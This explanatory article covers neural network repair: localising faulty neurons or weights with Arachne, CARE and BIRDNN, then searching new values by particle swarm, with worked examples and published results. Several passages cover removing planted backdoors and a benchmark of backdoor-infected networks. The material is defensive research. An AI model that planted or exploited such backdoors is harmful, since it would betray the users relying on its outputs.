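# Repairing trained neural networks by changing selected neurons and weights

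## What does it mean to repair a trained neural network?

Neural network repair means changing a trained network to stop one specified kind of wrong behaviour while keeping its other behaviour the same. The wrong behaviour may be a confusion between two classes of image, unequal treatment of men and women, a response to a hidden trigger that an attacker planted in the training data, or toxic text from a language model. The change, called a patch, is either a set of new values for some of the network's internal numbers or a small added component. Much of the work comes from software engineering, which already had tools that edit faulty source code until it passes its tests. Most early experiments used small image classifiers.

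### A network small enough to work by hand

Take an invented network that sorts pictures into cats and dogs, and suppose that each picture has only two pixels, with brightness x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1. A neuron multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and a constant (the bias), and puts the sum through a fixed activation function. A common choice of function replaces negative sums by zero. The result is the neuron's activation. The invented network has two such neurons side by side, which form a layer:

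h₁ = max(0, 2x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

A last neuron, with no activation function, combines the two into a score:

s = 1·h₁ − 2·h₂ + 0

If the score is positive, the network classifies the input as a cat; otherwise, it classifies it as a dog. A network that sorts inputs into classes is called a classifier. One with many classes usually has one output per class and picks the class with the largest output. Nine numbers, six weights and three biases, determine everything the cat-and-dog network does, whereas real image classifiers have millions of weights and biases.

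Training finds those numbers. A loss function measures how far the output is from the right answer, here L = (t − s)², where the target t is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each weight. Training moves every weight a small step against its gradient, w ← w − α·∂L/∂w, where α is the learning rate, and repeats this over many labelled examples.

Picture A shows a cat, and both its pixels are 1. Both activations are then 1 and the score is −1, so the network labels it a dog, with a loss of 4. The gradient for the weight on h₁ in the score is 2(s − t)h₁ = −4. A step with α = 0.1 raises that weight from 1 to 1.4 and lowers the loss to 2.56. After four such steps in total, changing only this weight, the weight is about 2.18 and the score is about +0.18, so the network labels picture A a cat.

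This is a repair in miniature, and not a good one. Two dogs that the network already labelled correctly show why:

| Picture | x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ | Score before | Weight on h₁ raised to 2.18 | Weight on h₂ set to 0, last bias to −0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (cat) | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | −1 (wrong) | +0.18 | +0.1 |
| B (dog) | 0.5, 1 | 0, 0.5 | −1 | −1 | −0.9 |
| C (dog) | 0.8, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.6 | −0.4 | +0.54 (wrong) | −0.1 |

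Picture B keeps its score because h₁ is zero for that picture, so the weight on h₁ has no effect. Picture C is now misclassified as a cat. No value of this weight gets both A and C right, because A needs it above 2 and C needs it below 1.5. Changing two other numbers, as in the last column, gets all three pictures right. Whether a good patch exists can therefore depend on the choice of which numbers to change, which the field calls localisation.

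### The repair problem

Repairing a trained neural network means changing it so that it gives the right answers on a set of failing inputs, whose correct answers are supplied, and still gives the right answers on a set of passing inputs, which it already handles correctly. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019) set up the problem this way for their method, Arachne, in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Each repair attempt had one to five failing images to correct and 200 passing images to protect.

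Not every definition of repair requires preserving the network's correct behaviour. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) defines the task only as correcting wrong predictions, and measures the damage from the fix afterwards.

Some misbehaviour shows only across many inputs. An income predictor can give a plausible answer for each person and still favour men overall. The requirement is then a property, meaning a condition on the network's behaviour over many inputs. In *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022) aim for a network that satisfies the property and has the smallest possible "semantic distance" from the original, meaning the probability that the two networks give different answers to the same input. In their running example, a network predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year.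 Its rates of favourable predictions for women and men differ by 1.30 percentage points, but the property allows a difference of at most 1 percentage point.

### Counting repairs and damage

Suppose that a larger classifier gets 900 of 1,000 test images right. Of its 100 errors, 40 are cats labelled as dogs, and an engineer wants to fix these. The engineer picks 200 of the 900 correct images as passing inputs. After the patch, the classifier labels 30 of the 40 cats correctly, and the other 60 original errors remain. But it now misclassifies 2 of the 200 passing images and 16 of the other 700 images that it used to get right.

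| Measure | Definition | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Repair rate | share of failing inputs that the repaired network gets right | 30 / 40 = 75% |
| Break rate | share of the chosen passing inputs that the repaired network gets wrong | 2 / 200 = 1% |
| Negative flip rate | share of all test inputs that were right before the repair and are wrong after it | 18 / 1,000 = 1.8% |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 91.2%, but the increase does not show that the network now misclassifies 18 images it used to get right. Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) proposed the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training* to measure such errors in software updates generally. Their example is a photo manager whose new version makes fewer errors on average but mislabels old photos that the previous version labeled correctly.

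The repair rate depends on which inputs are counted in the denominator. If the engineer had counted all 100 errors as failing inputs, the same patch would have a repair rate of 30%. The formula in You and colleagues' paper divides by all test images, which would make it 3%. But their reported values only make sense as shares of the errors, because they report a repair rate above 70% for one method on a digit classifier that was wrong on 2.1% of its test images. The break rate can also make a patch look better than it is, since a search that protects 200 chosen images does not directly protect the other 700. In practice, Sun and colleagues replace semantic distance with the difference in accuracy. In the invented case that difference is 1.2 points, while the two networks disagree on at least 48 images, or 4.8%.

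Which number matters depends on the user. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes customers of the technology company Fujitsu who expect a network update to behave like an ordinary software update. Some require only that overall accuracy does not fall. Others want no previously correct image in the class under repair to fail. The invented patch meets the weaker demand, but it meets the stronger one only if none of the 18 broken images is a cat. In Fujitsu's trial, on a network that sorts images of cars into seven classes, very few repairs met the stronger demand on both training and test data, in some cases one or none.

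### Why not simply retrain?

The usual alternative to repair is retraining, which means training the whole network further on new or selected data. Training produced the network, so more training is the natural way to improve it.

Retraining needs data. Sohn and colleagues cite the cost of preparing training data as the major bottleneck in applied machine learning, and an engineer who has found five misread traffic signs may have little else to train on. A programmer who corrects a line of code can be reasonably certain that the bug is gone, but Sun and colleagues point out that retraining a network gives no such assurance about a particular fault. The loss is normally an average over all the training data, so forty misclassified images of cats have little effect on it.

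Changing a network to fix some errors can also introduce new ones. Yan and colleagues compared two copies of ResNet-152, a large image classifier, that differed only in their random starting weights. Both reached 78.3% accuracy on ImageNet, yet they differed on 10.4% of the validation images. If half of those differences are losses, replacing one copy with the other would introduce errors on about 5.2% of the images (the negative flip rate) with no gain in accuracy. Training from scratch is the most disruptive case, and a short round of further training from the existing weights would probably disturb less. But even a few new errors can matter in safety-critical systems, which Tokui, Tokumoto and colleagues (2022) consider in *NeuRecover*. Engineers must investigate failures in these systems and explain them to others, so new failures mean repeating that work even if total accuracy has improved.

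Sohn and colleagues, who developed Arachne, present a patch as a stopgap that trades one behaviour against another and can serve until somebody retrains the network properly on a large and varied dataset. In their comparison, retraining gave higher overall accuracy but disturbed more classes unrelated to the fault. They concede that their version of retraining was too simple for the comparison to be conclusive, since it used only the handful of images that Arachne had.

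Later measurements weaken the argument that narrow repairs save time, because they are not always faster than retraining. You et al. timed 16 methods. On DenseNet-121, an ImageNet classifier with 249 layers by their count, the methods that adjust selected neurons took from about 2 to 144 hours, while one that retrains on representative failures took 12.

Nusrat and Nusrat (2026), in *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks*, studied small networks of 433 weights and biases that screen radiotherapy planning requests. They planted flaws in 18 of them and had a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, rewrite the numbers directly. Its edits removed 16 of the flaws and changed a median of 3 numbers. Retraining with the networks' original schedule took about three seconds, removed all 18 flaws, and changed 432 or 433 numbers each time. Retraining also did little harm, with a median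 of 3 newly wrong decisions among some 417,000. They could label any request correctly by following a written protocol, which is possible in few real tasks.

The small patch's remaining advantage is that a physicist can read its three changed numbers and check them, but a short list of changes can still be unsafe. Several of the language model's edits used weights so large that the edits failed in 16-bit arithmetic, which many systems use for speed. In most of those cases, the network then sent every request to automated planning, including those that a physicist should have seen.

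In *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, Li, Cai and colleagues (2026) deliberately broke four public vision models and tried to restore them. Retraining on only 200 to 500 labelled images often lowered the score further. The choice between patching and retraining seems to depend less on computing time than on how much labelled data an engineer has and whether anyone must account for each change.

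### Faults that nobody wrote

In ordinary software, somebody wrote the faulty line, and the correction shows where it was. A neural network's errors, such as confusing cats with dogs, emerge from training, and some are expected. A classifier with 90% accuracy is performing to specification when it fails on the other 10%. Sohn and colleagues therefore treat it as a philosophical question whether a misbehaving network contains a fault at all. Without documented causes, researchers also can't assemble a collection of known faults for testing repair methods, so Sohn and colleagues created their own by stopping training early.

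Sun and colleagues add that every neuron in the network may contribute to a wrong answer, and blaming all of them doesn't help someone choose which to change. Even a successful patch does not prove that the weights it changed caused the error. It is therefore safer to use "fault" only for a specified kind of wrong behaviour, and to treat localisation as a choice of where to intervene.

Some faults have a definite origin. Li and colleagues planted faults that imitate accidents in moving a model between systems, in which the colour channels arrive in reverse order or a converter flips the small grids of weights that scan the image. Flipping the grids back restores the original weights exactly, but there are no correct original weights to restore when the fault is a confusion left over from training.

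Repairing a network's weights is different from correcting mistakes in the code that trains it. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 types of such mistakes, including a wrong loss function, a wrong learning rate and a missing layer. Programmers correct them by editing the program or its settings and training again. These mistakes often have more than one good correction. When the researchers accepted alternative changes that worked as well as the recorded one, the best recall (the share of relevant faults identified) among the conventional diagnostic tools rose from 0.31 to 0.61. Weight repair begins after the training code has run. Sohn and colleagues do not expect it to fix a network whose architecture, the arrangement of its layers, does not suit the task.

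### Three scales of repair

You and colleagues sort 36 published methods by how much of the network they treat as possibly faulty. Model-level methods attribute errors to the data or the training process and usually retrain all the weights on added or specially selected examples, so they are a targeted form of retraining. Layer-level methods change particular layers or the network's structure, often by solving constraints. Neuron-level methods adjust only selected neurons or weights. One example is Arachne, which searches for new values with a swarm of candidate patches. In the tests by You and colleagues, model-level methods corrected the largest share of errors, although narrower changes should disturb the network less.

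## How are the neurons or weights to change chosen?

Neuron-level repair methods choose which neurons or weights to change before searching for new values, because searching over all of them takes too much computation. The search has to run the network on its failing and passing inputs for every candidate patch, and each extra weight adds another value to find. In a traffic-sign classifier that Sohn and colleagues repaired with Arachne in 2019, the last layer alone had 176,128 weights, connecting 4,096 neurons to 43 outputs.

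Sun and colleagues also tested repair without selecting neurons first. They let a search change every weight in several small networks, but gave it only as much time as it had taken when limited to at most a tenth of the neurons. On six fairness tasks, the unrestricted search reduced unfairness by 68% on average, but accuracy fell by 20 percentage points, compared with 1.5 points when only selected neurons were changed. On three networks with backdoors, it cut the attack's success rate by 36%, compared with 99% for the restricted search. Giving the unrestricted search more time would probably have narrowed these gaps.

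Ordinary debugging is only a loose model for choosing which neurons or weights to change. *FairFLRep* (2025), a paper on repairing unfair networks, explains that debugging tools treat a line of code as suspicious if many failing tests and few passing tests run it. In a neural network, nearly every input passes through nearly every weight, so researchers need other ways to score the weights.

### Arachne's two scores

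The 2019 version of Arachne considers only the weights between the last hidden layer and the outputs. Sohn and colleagues reasoned that a change nearer the input would spread further, because the rest of the network builds on it, though they conceded that this restriction looked too tight. Each weight gets two scores, computed on the failing inputs:

- The gradient loss is ∂L/∂w, the same derivative that training uses.
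- The forward impact is the weight multiplied by the activation that reaches it. If it is large, the weight contributes a lot to the output as things stand.

A weight can strongly influence an answer without being responsible for the mistake in it, so Sohn and colleagues did not merge the two scores. Arachne first keeps the weights with the largest gradients, 20 for each failing input. From these it takes the Pareto front, which is the set of weights that no other weight beats on both scores. Suppose that four weights have these scores:

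| Weight | Gradient loss | Forward impact | On the Pareto front? |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.2 | Yes: no weight has a larger gradient |
| b | 0.6 | 0.7 | Yes: a has less impact, and d has a smaller gradient |
| c | 0.5 | 0.6 | No: b is higher on both |
| d | 0.1 | 0.8 | Yes: no weight has more impact |

Only c is left off the front, although it scores fairly well on both measures, while d stays on it with a gradient of 0.1. *FairFLRep*, which restates the same rule for last-layer weights, describes the front as the weights that score high on both measures. The front in the example is wider than that, because the weight with the top score on either measure always qualifies. Arachne first filters weights by gradient, which removes many weights like d before it computes the front.

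For a single image, the two scores also overlap, because both grow with the activation of the neuron that the weight comes from. The gradient for the weight from neuron i to output j is δⱼ·oᵢ, where oᵢ is the neuron's activation and δⱼ is the error at the output. The forward impact is wᵢⱼ·oᵢ. In a standard classifier, which turns its outputs into probabilities, δⱼ is the probability of class j, minus 1 if j is the correct class. When such a network confidently labels a cat as a dog, the errors are large at the cat and dog outputs and small elsewhere. The highest-ranked weights therefore run from the most active neurons to those two outputs, and forward impact mainly raises the rank of weights that are already large.

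The cat-and-dog network from the introduction shows how the rule can go wrong. On picture A, the misclassified cat, both activations are 1, so both last-layer weights have a gradient of size 4. Their forward impacts are 1 and −2. If impacts are compared by size alone, the front contains only the weight on h₂. But changing that weight alone can't get all three pictures right, because A is classified correctly only if the weight is above −1, and C only if it is below about −1.33.

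### Counting the passing inputs

Scores from failing inputs alone give no warning that a weight also supports correct answers. Sohn, Kang and Yoo, in the 2022 revision of *Arachne*, therefore compute both scores twice, once on the failing inputs and once on an equally large random sample of passing inputs, and combine them:

score = (score on failing inputs) / (1 + score on passing inputs)

The added 1 prevents division by zero. In the cat-and-dog network, if A is the failing picture and C is the passing one, the gradients of the two last-layer weights are both 4 on A, but 0.96 and 0.72 on C. The combined gradient scores are 4/1.96 ≈ 2.04 for the weight on h₁ and 4/1.72 ≈ 2.33 for the weight on h₂, so the weight that has less effect on picture C now ranks higher.

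The revision also covers weights in earlier layers. Such a weight reaches the answer only through later neurons, so its forward impact needs two factors:

forward impact = (oᵢwᵢⱼ / Σₗ oₗwₗⱼ) × ∂O/∂oⱼ

The fraction is the weight's share of the total input to neuron j, and the derivative measures how strongly the final output O responds to that neuron. On three small image classifiers, the resulting front contained about 8 to 14 weights on average.

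Nobody knows which weights cause an ordinary misclassification, so Sohn and colleagues tested the revised rule on networks they had damaged themselves. They added random noise to one weight until the network classified at least 0.1% of the test images differently, then checked how high the rule ranked that weight among all the weights. Over 30 runs on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes, the altered weight ranked above 99.45% of the others on average, compared with 92.4% using gradients alone and 47% in a random order.

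This is a large improvement, but the altered weight still had more than 400 untouched weights ranked ahead of it on average, because ranking above 99.45% of the network's 79,400 weights leaves that many. A few bad runs may account for much of that average. By comparison, the front in the repair experiments on this network held about eight weights. The test also favored any rule that uses gradients, because the researchers damaged only weights whose gradient to the output was above average.

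### Fixing a neuron at a chosen value

Sun and colleagues' method, CARE, scores whole neurons in the hidden layers using ideas from causal inference, the branch of statistics that separates causes from coincidences. For example, patients who take a medicine may recover faster only because doctors give it mostly to the young. To isolate the medicine's effect, a researcher has to set who takes it, regardless of age. The notation do(x = β) means setting a quantity x to β in this way, rather than observing cases where x happens to equal β.

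In a neural network this experiment is easy. One overwrites the activation of a neuron with β and lets the later layers compute as usual. Causal tracing, a technique for locating stored facts in language models, also rests on overwriting activations. CARE's score for a neuron x is

ACE = E[y | do(x = β)]

Here y measures the misbehaviour and E is the average over inputs. CARE estimates this average by drawing many inputs, holding the neuron at β for all of them and averaging y. For a fairness fault, y = |N(p) − N(p′)|, where N is the network's output for the favourable answer and p and p′ are two people who differ only in, say, gender. For a backdoor, y is the output for the class that the attacker wants.

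The network in the income example has five hidden layers and 139 neurons. CARE drew about 12,400 samples and scored all the hidden neurons in two minutes. A few stood out, including the eleventh neuron of the third hidden layer and the third neuron of the fifth. CARE kept the top 10%, or 13 neurons, and a particle swarm then searched for new weights for only those neurons.

The running time is proportional to the number of neurons, because each needs its own set of runs. Changing one neuron at a time can also miss neurons that can substitute for each other, because the fault persists when only one of them is disabled. The repair method SHARPEN uses Shapley values, which average a neuron's contribution over many combinations of other neurons.

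Choosing the value β is a harder problem, because Sun and colleagues give no rule for it and the choice can change the ranking. Suppose one neuron carries most of the network's information about gender. Holding it at a single value stops it from carrying that information, so the average unfairness will probably fall. A ranking by the highest average misbehaviour, taken literally, would then put this neuron near the bottom, although it is an obvious candidate for repair.

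### Do gradients show only correlation?

Sun and colleagues argue that gradients are a poor guide to repair because they reflect statistical correlation, whereas a repair needs the neurons that cause the fault. This argument does not hold as stated, because the gradient of an output with respect to a neuron's activation is the effect of a very small intervention, in which the activation moves slightly while the input stays the same. A correlation comes from observing two quantities vary together.

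A gradient can miss the effect of a larger change. Suppose a neuron with activation v feeds another that computes max(0, v − 1). At v = 0.5 the result is 0, and small changes to v leave it at 0, so the gradient is zero. Setting v to 2 raises the result to 1. The better argument for CARE's score is that it measures the effects of large changes, which a repair may need to make.

Sun and colleagues also compared the rules in practice, running the same search on neurons chosen in three ways. These are averages of their results:

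| Faults | Measure | CARE's score | Gradients | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfairness (6 tasks) | Reduction in the fault | 62% | 74% | 74% |
| | Accuracy lost, in points | 1.5 | 17.8 | 11.8 |
| Backdoors (3 networks) | Reduction in the fault | 99% | 27% | 6% |
| Unsafe outputs (3 networks) | Reduction in the fault | 99.8% | 36% | 24% |

On the fairness tasks, changing the neurons chosen by gradient worked no better than changing random ones and reduced accuracy more. But the gradient rule ranked neurons by their effect on the favourable output, while CARE ranked them by their effect on the unfairness itself. A neuron can have a large gradient without contributing to the bias if it raises the predicted income of men and women equally. A fairer comparison would have used the gradient of the unfairness measure. The backdoor comparison seems fairer, since CARE's causal score there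 also concerns a single output, and it did clearly better than the gradient rule. However, the gradient rule's results on those three networks ranged from 2% to 70%, which is a lot of variation for so small a sample.

### Comparing activations on good and bad inputs

Other evidence suggests that a repair can do without interventions altogether. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, present BIRDNN, which simply compares each neuron's activation on failing inputs with its activation on passing ones. The larger the difference, the more "responsible" the neuron:

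r = Σ |h(n) − h(p)|, summed over every pair of a failing input n and a passing input p

In the cat-and-dog network, where picture A fails and B and C pass, h₁ scores |1 − 0| + |1 − 0.8| = 1.2 and h₂ scores |1 − 0.5| + |1 − 0.6| = 0.9. BIRDNN would therefore start with h₁, whereas Arachne's 2019 rule picked the weight on h₂. Changing either neuron can fully repair the network, which classifies all three pictures correctly if h₁ becomes max(0, 3x₁ + 2x₂ − 2.9) or if h₂ becomes a constant 0.45.

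Thousands of inputs produce a great many pairs, so Liang and colleagues also give a faster formula. It adds up each neuron's activations over the failing inputs and over the passing inputs, then takes the difference between the two totals. This loses some information. For example, if a neuron's activations are 0 and 2 on two failing inputs and 1 on each of two passing inputs, the pairwise score is 4, but the difference between the totals is 0.

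Liang and colleagues compared BIRDNN with CARE on three small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network violated a safety requirement on part of its input range. BIRDNN chose ten neurons in under a tenth of a second, while CARE took 36 to 41 seconds to choose. After the search, BIRDNN's repairs removed every violation in the test samples and CARE's removed at least 99.35%, and neither method made any of the sampled correct answers wrong. The choice of neurons matters, because random selection removed only 2% and 7% of the violations on two of the same networks in Sun and colleagues' tests. But BIRDNN's score measures only an association between activation and failure, so a causal score does not seem necessary, at least for these networks.

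When restricted to any one of the six layers in one of the networks, BIRDNN still removed at least 99.96% of the sampled violations, again without damaging the network's behaviour on the sampled correct inputs. If a repair can succeed in almost any layer, success in one does not show that the fault was there. The number of neurons changed mattered more than the layer, since five were enough in every layer, while one or three failed in some.

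*Interpretability based Neural Network Repair* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses another method, called INNER, to choose neurons in the hidden layers. It estimates how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour with a model probe, an interpretability tool. A probe is usually a simple classifier trained on a layer's activations to find out what information they contain. You et al. describe the target as the influential features in the hidden layers. INNER then adjusts the selected neurons so that they extract the right features from the failing inputs.

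Chen and colleagues also used INNER to choose the neurons for other repair methods, and those methods' results improved. This test is useful because it changes how the neurons are chosen but keeps each method's own way of finding new weights. Comparisons between complete methods, such as BIRDNN and CARE, cannot separate the effects of these two steps. NeuRecover instead chooses what to change by comparing the current network with earlier versions from its training.

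All these rules depend on the failing inputs that an engineer happens to have. *VeRe Verification Guided Synthesis for Repairing Deep Neural Networks* (2024) criticises gradient and causal methods for this dependence and for using rules of thumb to select layers and neurons. For example, if the failing photographs are darker than the passing ones, a rule based on activation differences will give high scores to neurons that respond to brightness, even if they have nothing to do with the mistake.

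### Same search, different weights

In 2019, Sohn and colleagues tested how much Arachne's selection rule contributes by replacing it and leaving the rest of the method unchanged, which is called an ablation. For each dataset they made 30 repair attempts, each on a single misclassified training image. The table gives the share of images that the search corrected on traffic signs and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

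| Dataset | Both scores | Gradients alone | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 63% (19 of 30) | 33% (10) | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 37% (11 of 30) | 23% (7) | 0% |

So the choice of weights can decide whether the search succeeds. The advantage of two scores over one is less certain, because on CIFAR-10 it is only four runs out of 30, which could easily be chance. The rules also supplied different numbers of weights. In these runs, the gradient and random rules each picked one weight, because Sohn and colleagues matched the number of weights to the number of failing images. The Pareto front could include several, which gave the search more weights to change.

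Random selection had almost no chance of success. To correct a misclassification, a last-layer patch has to raise the output for the correct class or lower the output for the wrongly predicted class. Only 2 in 43 of the last-layer weights in the traffic-sign network feed one of those two outputs, and 2 in 10 in the CIFAR-10 network. A stronger baseline would have picked at random among the weights that feed those two outputs.

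Sohn and colleagues had also stopped training the networks early, at 87% and 85% accuracy on the training images, and they judged each repair on the same image that the search had used. The repair rates therefore measure how often a search can correct an image it has been given, and give no evidence about similar images.

A separate experiment gives some evidence that the rule's choice of weights depends on the particular fault. Sohn and colleagues gave Arachne five images at a time that had been misclassified in the same way, and repeated this 30 times with different images. The rule picked about five weights per run. For each kind of mistake, it made 127 to 163 picks in total but chose only 52 to 86 different weights. When the five mistakes in each run were unrelated, the number of different weights rose to between 101 and 150.

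The 2022 ablation by Sohn and colleagues is fairer because the networks were fully trained, though smaller, and all three rules selected about the same number of weights. Each run tried to correct a random tenth of the network's test errors, or between 107 and 277 images.

| Dataset | Rule | Repair rate | Break rate | Net change in correct test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Both scores | 10.8% | 3.1% | −14.4 |
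| | Gradients alone | 13.6% | 5.9% | −103.4 |
| | Random | 1.7% | 0.1% | +9.1 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Both scores | 8.7% | 0.7% | −17.2 |
| | Gradients alone | 9.5% | 0.8% | −20.0 |
| | Random | 5.4% | 0.3% | −6.2 |
| Traffic signs | Both scores | 13.0% | 0.7% | +7.5 |
| | Gradients alone | 10.7% | 0.8% | −8.1 |
| | Random | 0.9% | 0.0% | +4.8 |

Choosing weights by gradient alone now repaired slightly more images than the fuller rule on two of the three datasets, but it also broke more, most clearly on CIFAR-10. Sohn and colleagues suspect that a weight with a large gradient may have little forward impact, so the search has to change it drastically to flip an answer, which disturbs the network's answers on other images. On this evidence, the fuller rule helps mainly by breaking fewer images. Randomly chosen weights achieved more than half of the fuller rule's repair rate on Fashion-MNIST, and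 on two datasets they left the network with more correct test images than the fuller rule did, largely because they changed so little.

These repair experiments cannot show whether a rule found the right neurons or weights. For backdoors, *BDefects4NN* (2024) makes this check possible by providing 1,654 networks whose infected neurons are known, covering four kinds of attack, four network designs and three datasets. Six localisation rules and two repair techniques had only limited success on them. The number of infected neurons varies across these networks, whereas Arachne's planted fault was a single altered weight. Near-perfect rankings on that easier test may not predict how well a rule finds faults that many neurons share.

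## How does particle swarm search find better weights?

Particle swarm optimisation (PSO) tests many candidate patches at once and repeatedly moves each one towards the best patches found so far. In Arachne's 2019 experiments, localisation usually left about five weights to set, so each candidate patch was a list of about five numbers. Each list is a point, called a particle, in a space with one dimension per weight.

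Kennedy and Eberhart described the method in *Particle Swarm Optimization* (1995). It grew out of their simulations of bird flocks looking for food. In one of their first tests, a swarm of 20 particles searched for the 13 weights and biases of a neural network that had to output 1 when exactly one of its two inputs was 1. The swarm found good enough values in about 31 iterations on average. Localisation reduces the repair of a much larger network to a search of roughly this size.

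### How a particle moves

For each particle, the algorithm stores a position x (the candidate weight values), a velocity v (how far each value will move in the next step) and a personal best p, the best position that this particle has reached. It also stores the swarm best g, the best position that any particle has reached. In every iteration it puts each particle's values into the network, runs the failing and passing inputs, and scores the result with a fitness function. It then updates the best positions and moves every particle:

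v ← ωv + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x)

x ← x + v

The inertia ω sets how much of the old velocity carries over. The random numbers r₁ and r₂ set how strongly the two best positions pull on the particle. They are drawn anew at each update, usually separately for each weight.

In this example, a single weight starts at 0.5 with zero velocity, and another particle has already found a better value, 0.9. Sun and colleagues set ω to 0.8 in CARE and draw r₁ and r₂ between 0 and 0.41. The table shows example draws. We assume the first new value, 0.62, scores worse than 0.5, so the personal best stays at 0.5.

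| Step | r₁, r₂ | New velocity | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10, 0.30 | 0.8·0 + 0.10·(0.5 − 0.5) + 0.30·(0.9 − 0.5) = 0.12 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 0.20, 0.25 | 0.8·0.12 + 0.20·(0.5 − 0.62) + 0.25·(0.9 − 0.62) = 0.142 | 0.762 |

The second step is longer than the first because most of the old velocity carried over, even though the weight is now closer to 0.9. This momentum can take a particle past the swarm best, where it tests values no particle has tried. When Kennedy and Eberhart removed the momentum, the method became poor at finding the best point overall.

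Too much momentum causes trouble as well. As Poli, Kennedy and Blackwell (2007), in *Particle swarm optimization*, explain, velocities grow out of control within a few iterations unless something damps them. One remedy is an inertia below 1, often high at first, for wide exploration, and lower later, for fine adjustment. Another is to multiply the whole velocity formula by a constant:

v ← χ(v + r₁(p − x) + r₂(g − x))

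Poli and colleagues give χ ≈ 0.73 as the usual value, with r₁ and r₂ each drawn between 0 and 2.05, so the upper limits add up to 4.1. Arachne's 2019 version uses the same formula and χ, but Sohn and colleagues set each limit to 4.1, which doubles the pulls. When a particle's personal best and the swarm best coincide, the usual setting moves the particle towards them by about 1.5 times the distance on average, not counting momentum. Arachne's setting moves it about 3 times the distance, so it overshoots widely.

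They also kept the velocity between one fifth of the range of the last layer's weights and five times that range. If the lower limit works as they describe, every selected weight must move by at least a fifth of the range in each iteration, which would make small corrections difficult.

The two methods also start their swarms differently. CARE places every particle at the network's original weights with zero velocity. If the program did exactly this, the swarm would never move, because p, g and x would be equal and every term in the formula would be zero. The program presumably adds some variation. Arachne draws each starting value from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of all the weights in the last layer. Its particles therefore start at values typical of the layer, which may be far from the trained values of the selected weights, because localisation tends to select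 unusually large weights.

### Why search without gradients?

A repair is meant to fix as many failing inputs and break as few passing inputs as possible, and neither count has a useful gradient. An engineer could adjust five selected weights by following the gradient of a loss function, as training does, but that would not optimise the two counts directly.

In the cat-and-dog network from the introduction, raising the weight on h₁ from 1 changes no label until the weight passes 1.5, when the network starts labelling picture C, a dog, as a cat. The next change comes when the weight passes 2 and the network labels picture A a cat too. Both counts are flat between these jumps, so their gradient is zero and doesn't show which way to change the weight. At the jumps, the gradient does not exist.

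Training uses the loss because it is smooth, but the loss is only a substitute for the counts. The first training step in the introduction lowered the loss on picture A, but the network still labelled A a dog. PSO needs only a score for each candidate, so the score can include counts, losses or anything else an engineer can measure.

In exchange, the network has to run many more times. With 100 particles, 100 iterations and 205 inputs, a single repair can take about 2 million classifications. The search also may not find the best patch, or any patch that works.

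A swarm also has trouble with flat stretches, where candidates all score the same. If every candidate fixes nothing and breaks nothing, counts alone cannot rank them, and the swarm has no better position to move towards. Repair tools for ordinary source code have the same problem when they score a candidate only by how many tests it passes. Sohn and colleagues therefore combined the counts with the loss, so that a candidate can score better for moving the network's output for an image closer to the right answer, even before the predicted label changes.

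### Arachne's fitness function

The 2019 fitness function, which the search tries to maximise, has one term for the failing inputs and one for the passing inputs:

fitness = (patched + 1) / (loss on failing inputs + 1) + (intact + 1) / (loss on passing inputs + 1)

Here "patched" is the number of failing inputs the candidate corrects, and "intact" is the number of passing inputs it still gets right. The added 1 in each numerator lets the loss affect the score even when a count is zero.

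Suppose there are 5 failing and 200 passing inputs. A candidate patch lowers the loss on the failing inputs from 2 to 1 and leaves the loss on the passing inputs at 0.1.

| Candidate | Fixed | Broken | Calculation | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 0 | 0 | 1/3 + 201/1.1 | 183.06 |
| First patch | 3 | 1 | 4/2 + 200/1.1 | 183.82 |
| Second patch | 3 | 2 | 4/2 + 199/1.1 | 182.91 |

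The first patch would score higher than the original weights, but the second would not. Each broken image lowers the score by about 0.91 here. The failing term cannot exceed 6, so even a patch that corrects all five images perfectly can break at most six passing images before its score falls below that of the original weights.

This formula can reward a candidate more for making the network more confident in answers that were already right than for repairing wrong ones. Halving the loss on the passing inputs, from 0.1 to 0.05, raises a candidate's fitness by 8.7 even if it fixes nothing, while correcting all five failing images adds at most 5.7. It is unclear how often this happened in the experiments, but Sohn and colleagues removed the incentive in 2022 by giving every correctly classified image the same score, whatever its loss.

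### Cats labelled as dogs

For each of three image datasets, Sohn and colleagues picked the three most frequent confusions in a network whose training they had stopped early. They ran Arachne 30 times on each confusion, with five failing images and 200 passing ones per run. Each run used a swarm of 100 particles, changed only weights in the last layer, and stopped after 100 iterations or after ten iterations without improvement.

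On CIFAR-10, the network's most frequent mistake was labeling cats as dogs. Across runs with five such images each, Arachne corrected 49% of the images. In 80% of the runs, it corrected at least one without causing an error on any of the 200 images the network had classified correctly. When the five images had unrelated mistakes, it corrected only 18% of them, probably because changing a few last-layer weights cannot fix several different mistakes at once.

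The patches affected many more cats than the five in each run. The number of cats labelled as dogs fell by 27.5% across all the training images and 21.3% across all the test images.

New errors on dogs offset much of this gain. On the 10,000 test images, an average patch corrected about 90 cats but caused the network to misclassify about 51 dogs it had previously got right. A patch to the last layer cannot give the network a new way of telling the two animals apart, because the earlier layers still compute the same activations. It can only change how much each activation counts towards each class. If an activation now counts more towards "cat", every picture that produces it moves towards "cat", including pictures of dogs that were close to the boundary. Sohn and colleagues describe this as a shift in the network's internal priorities and do not expect it to improve general accuracy.

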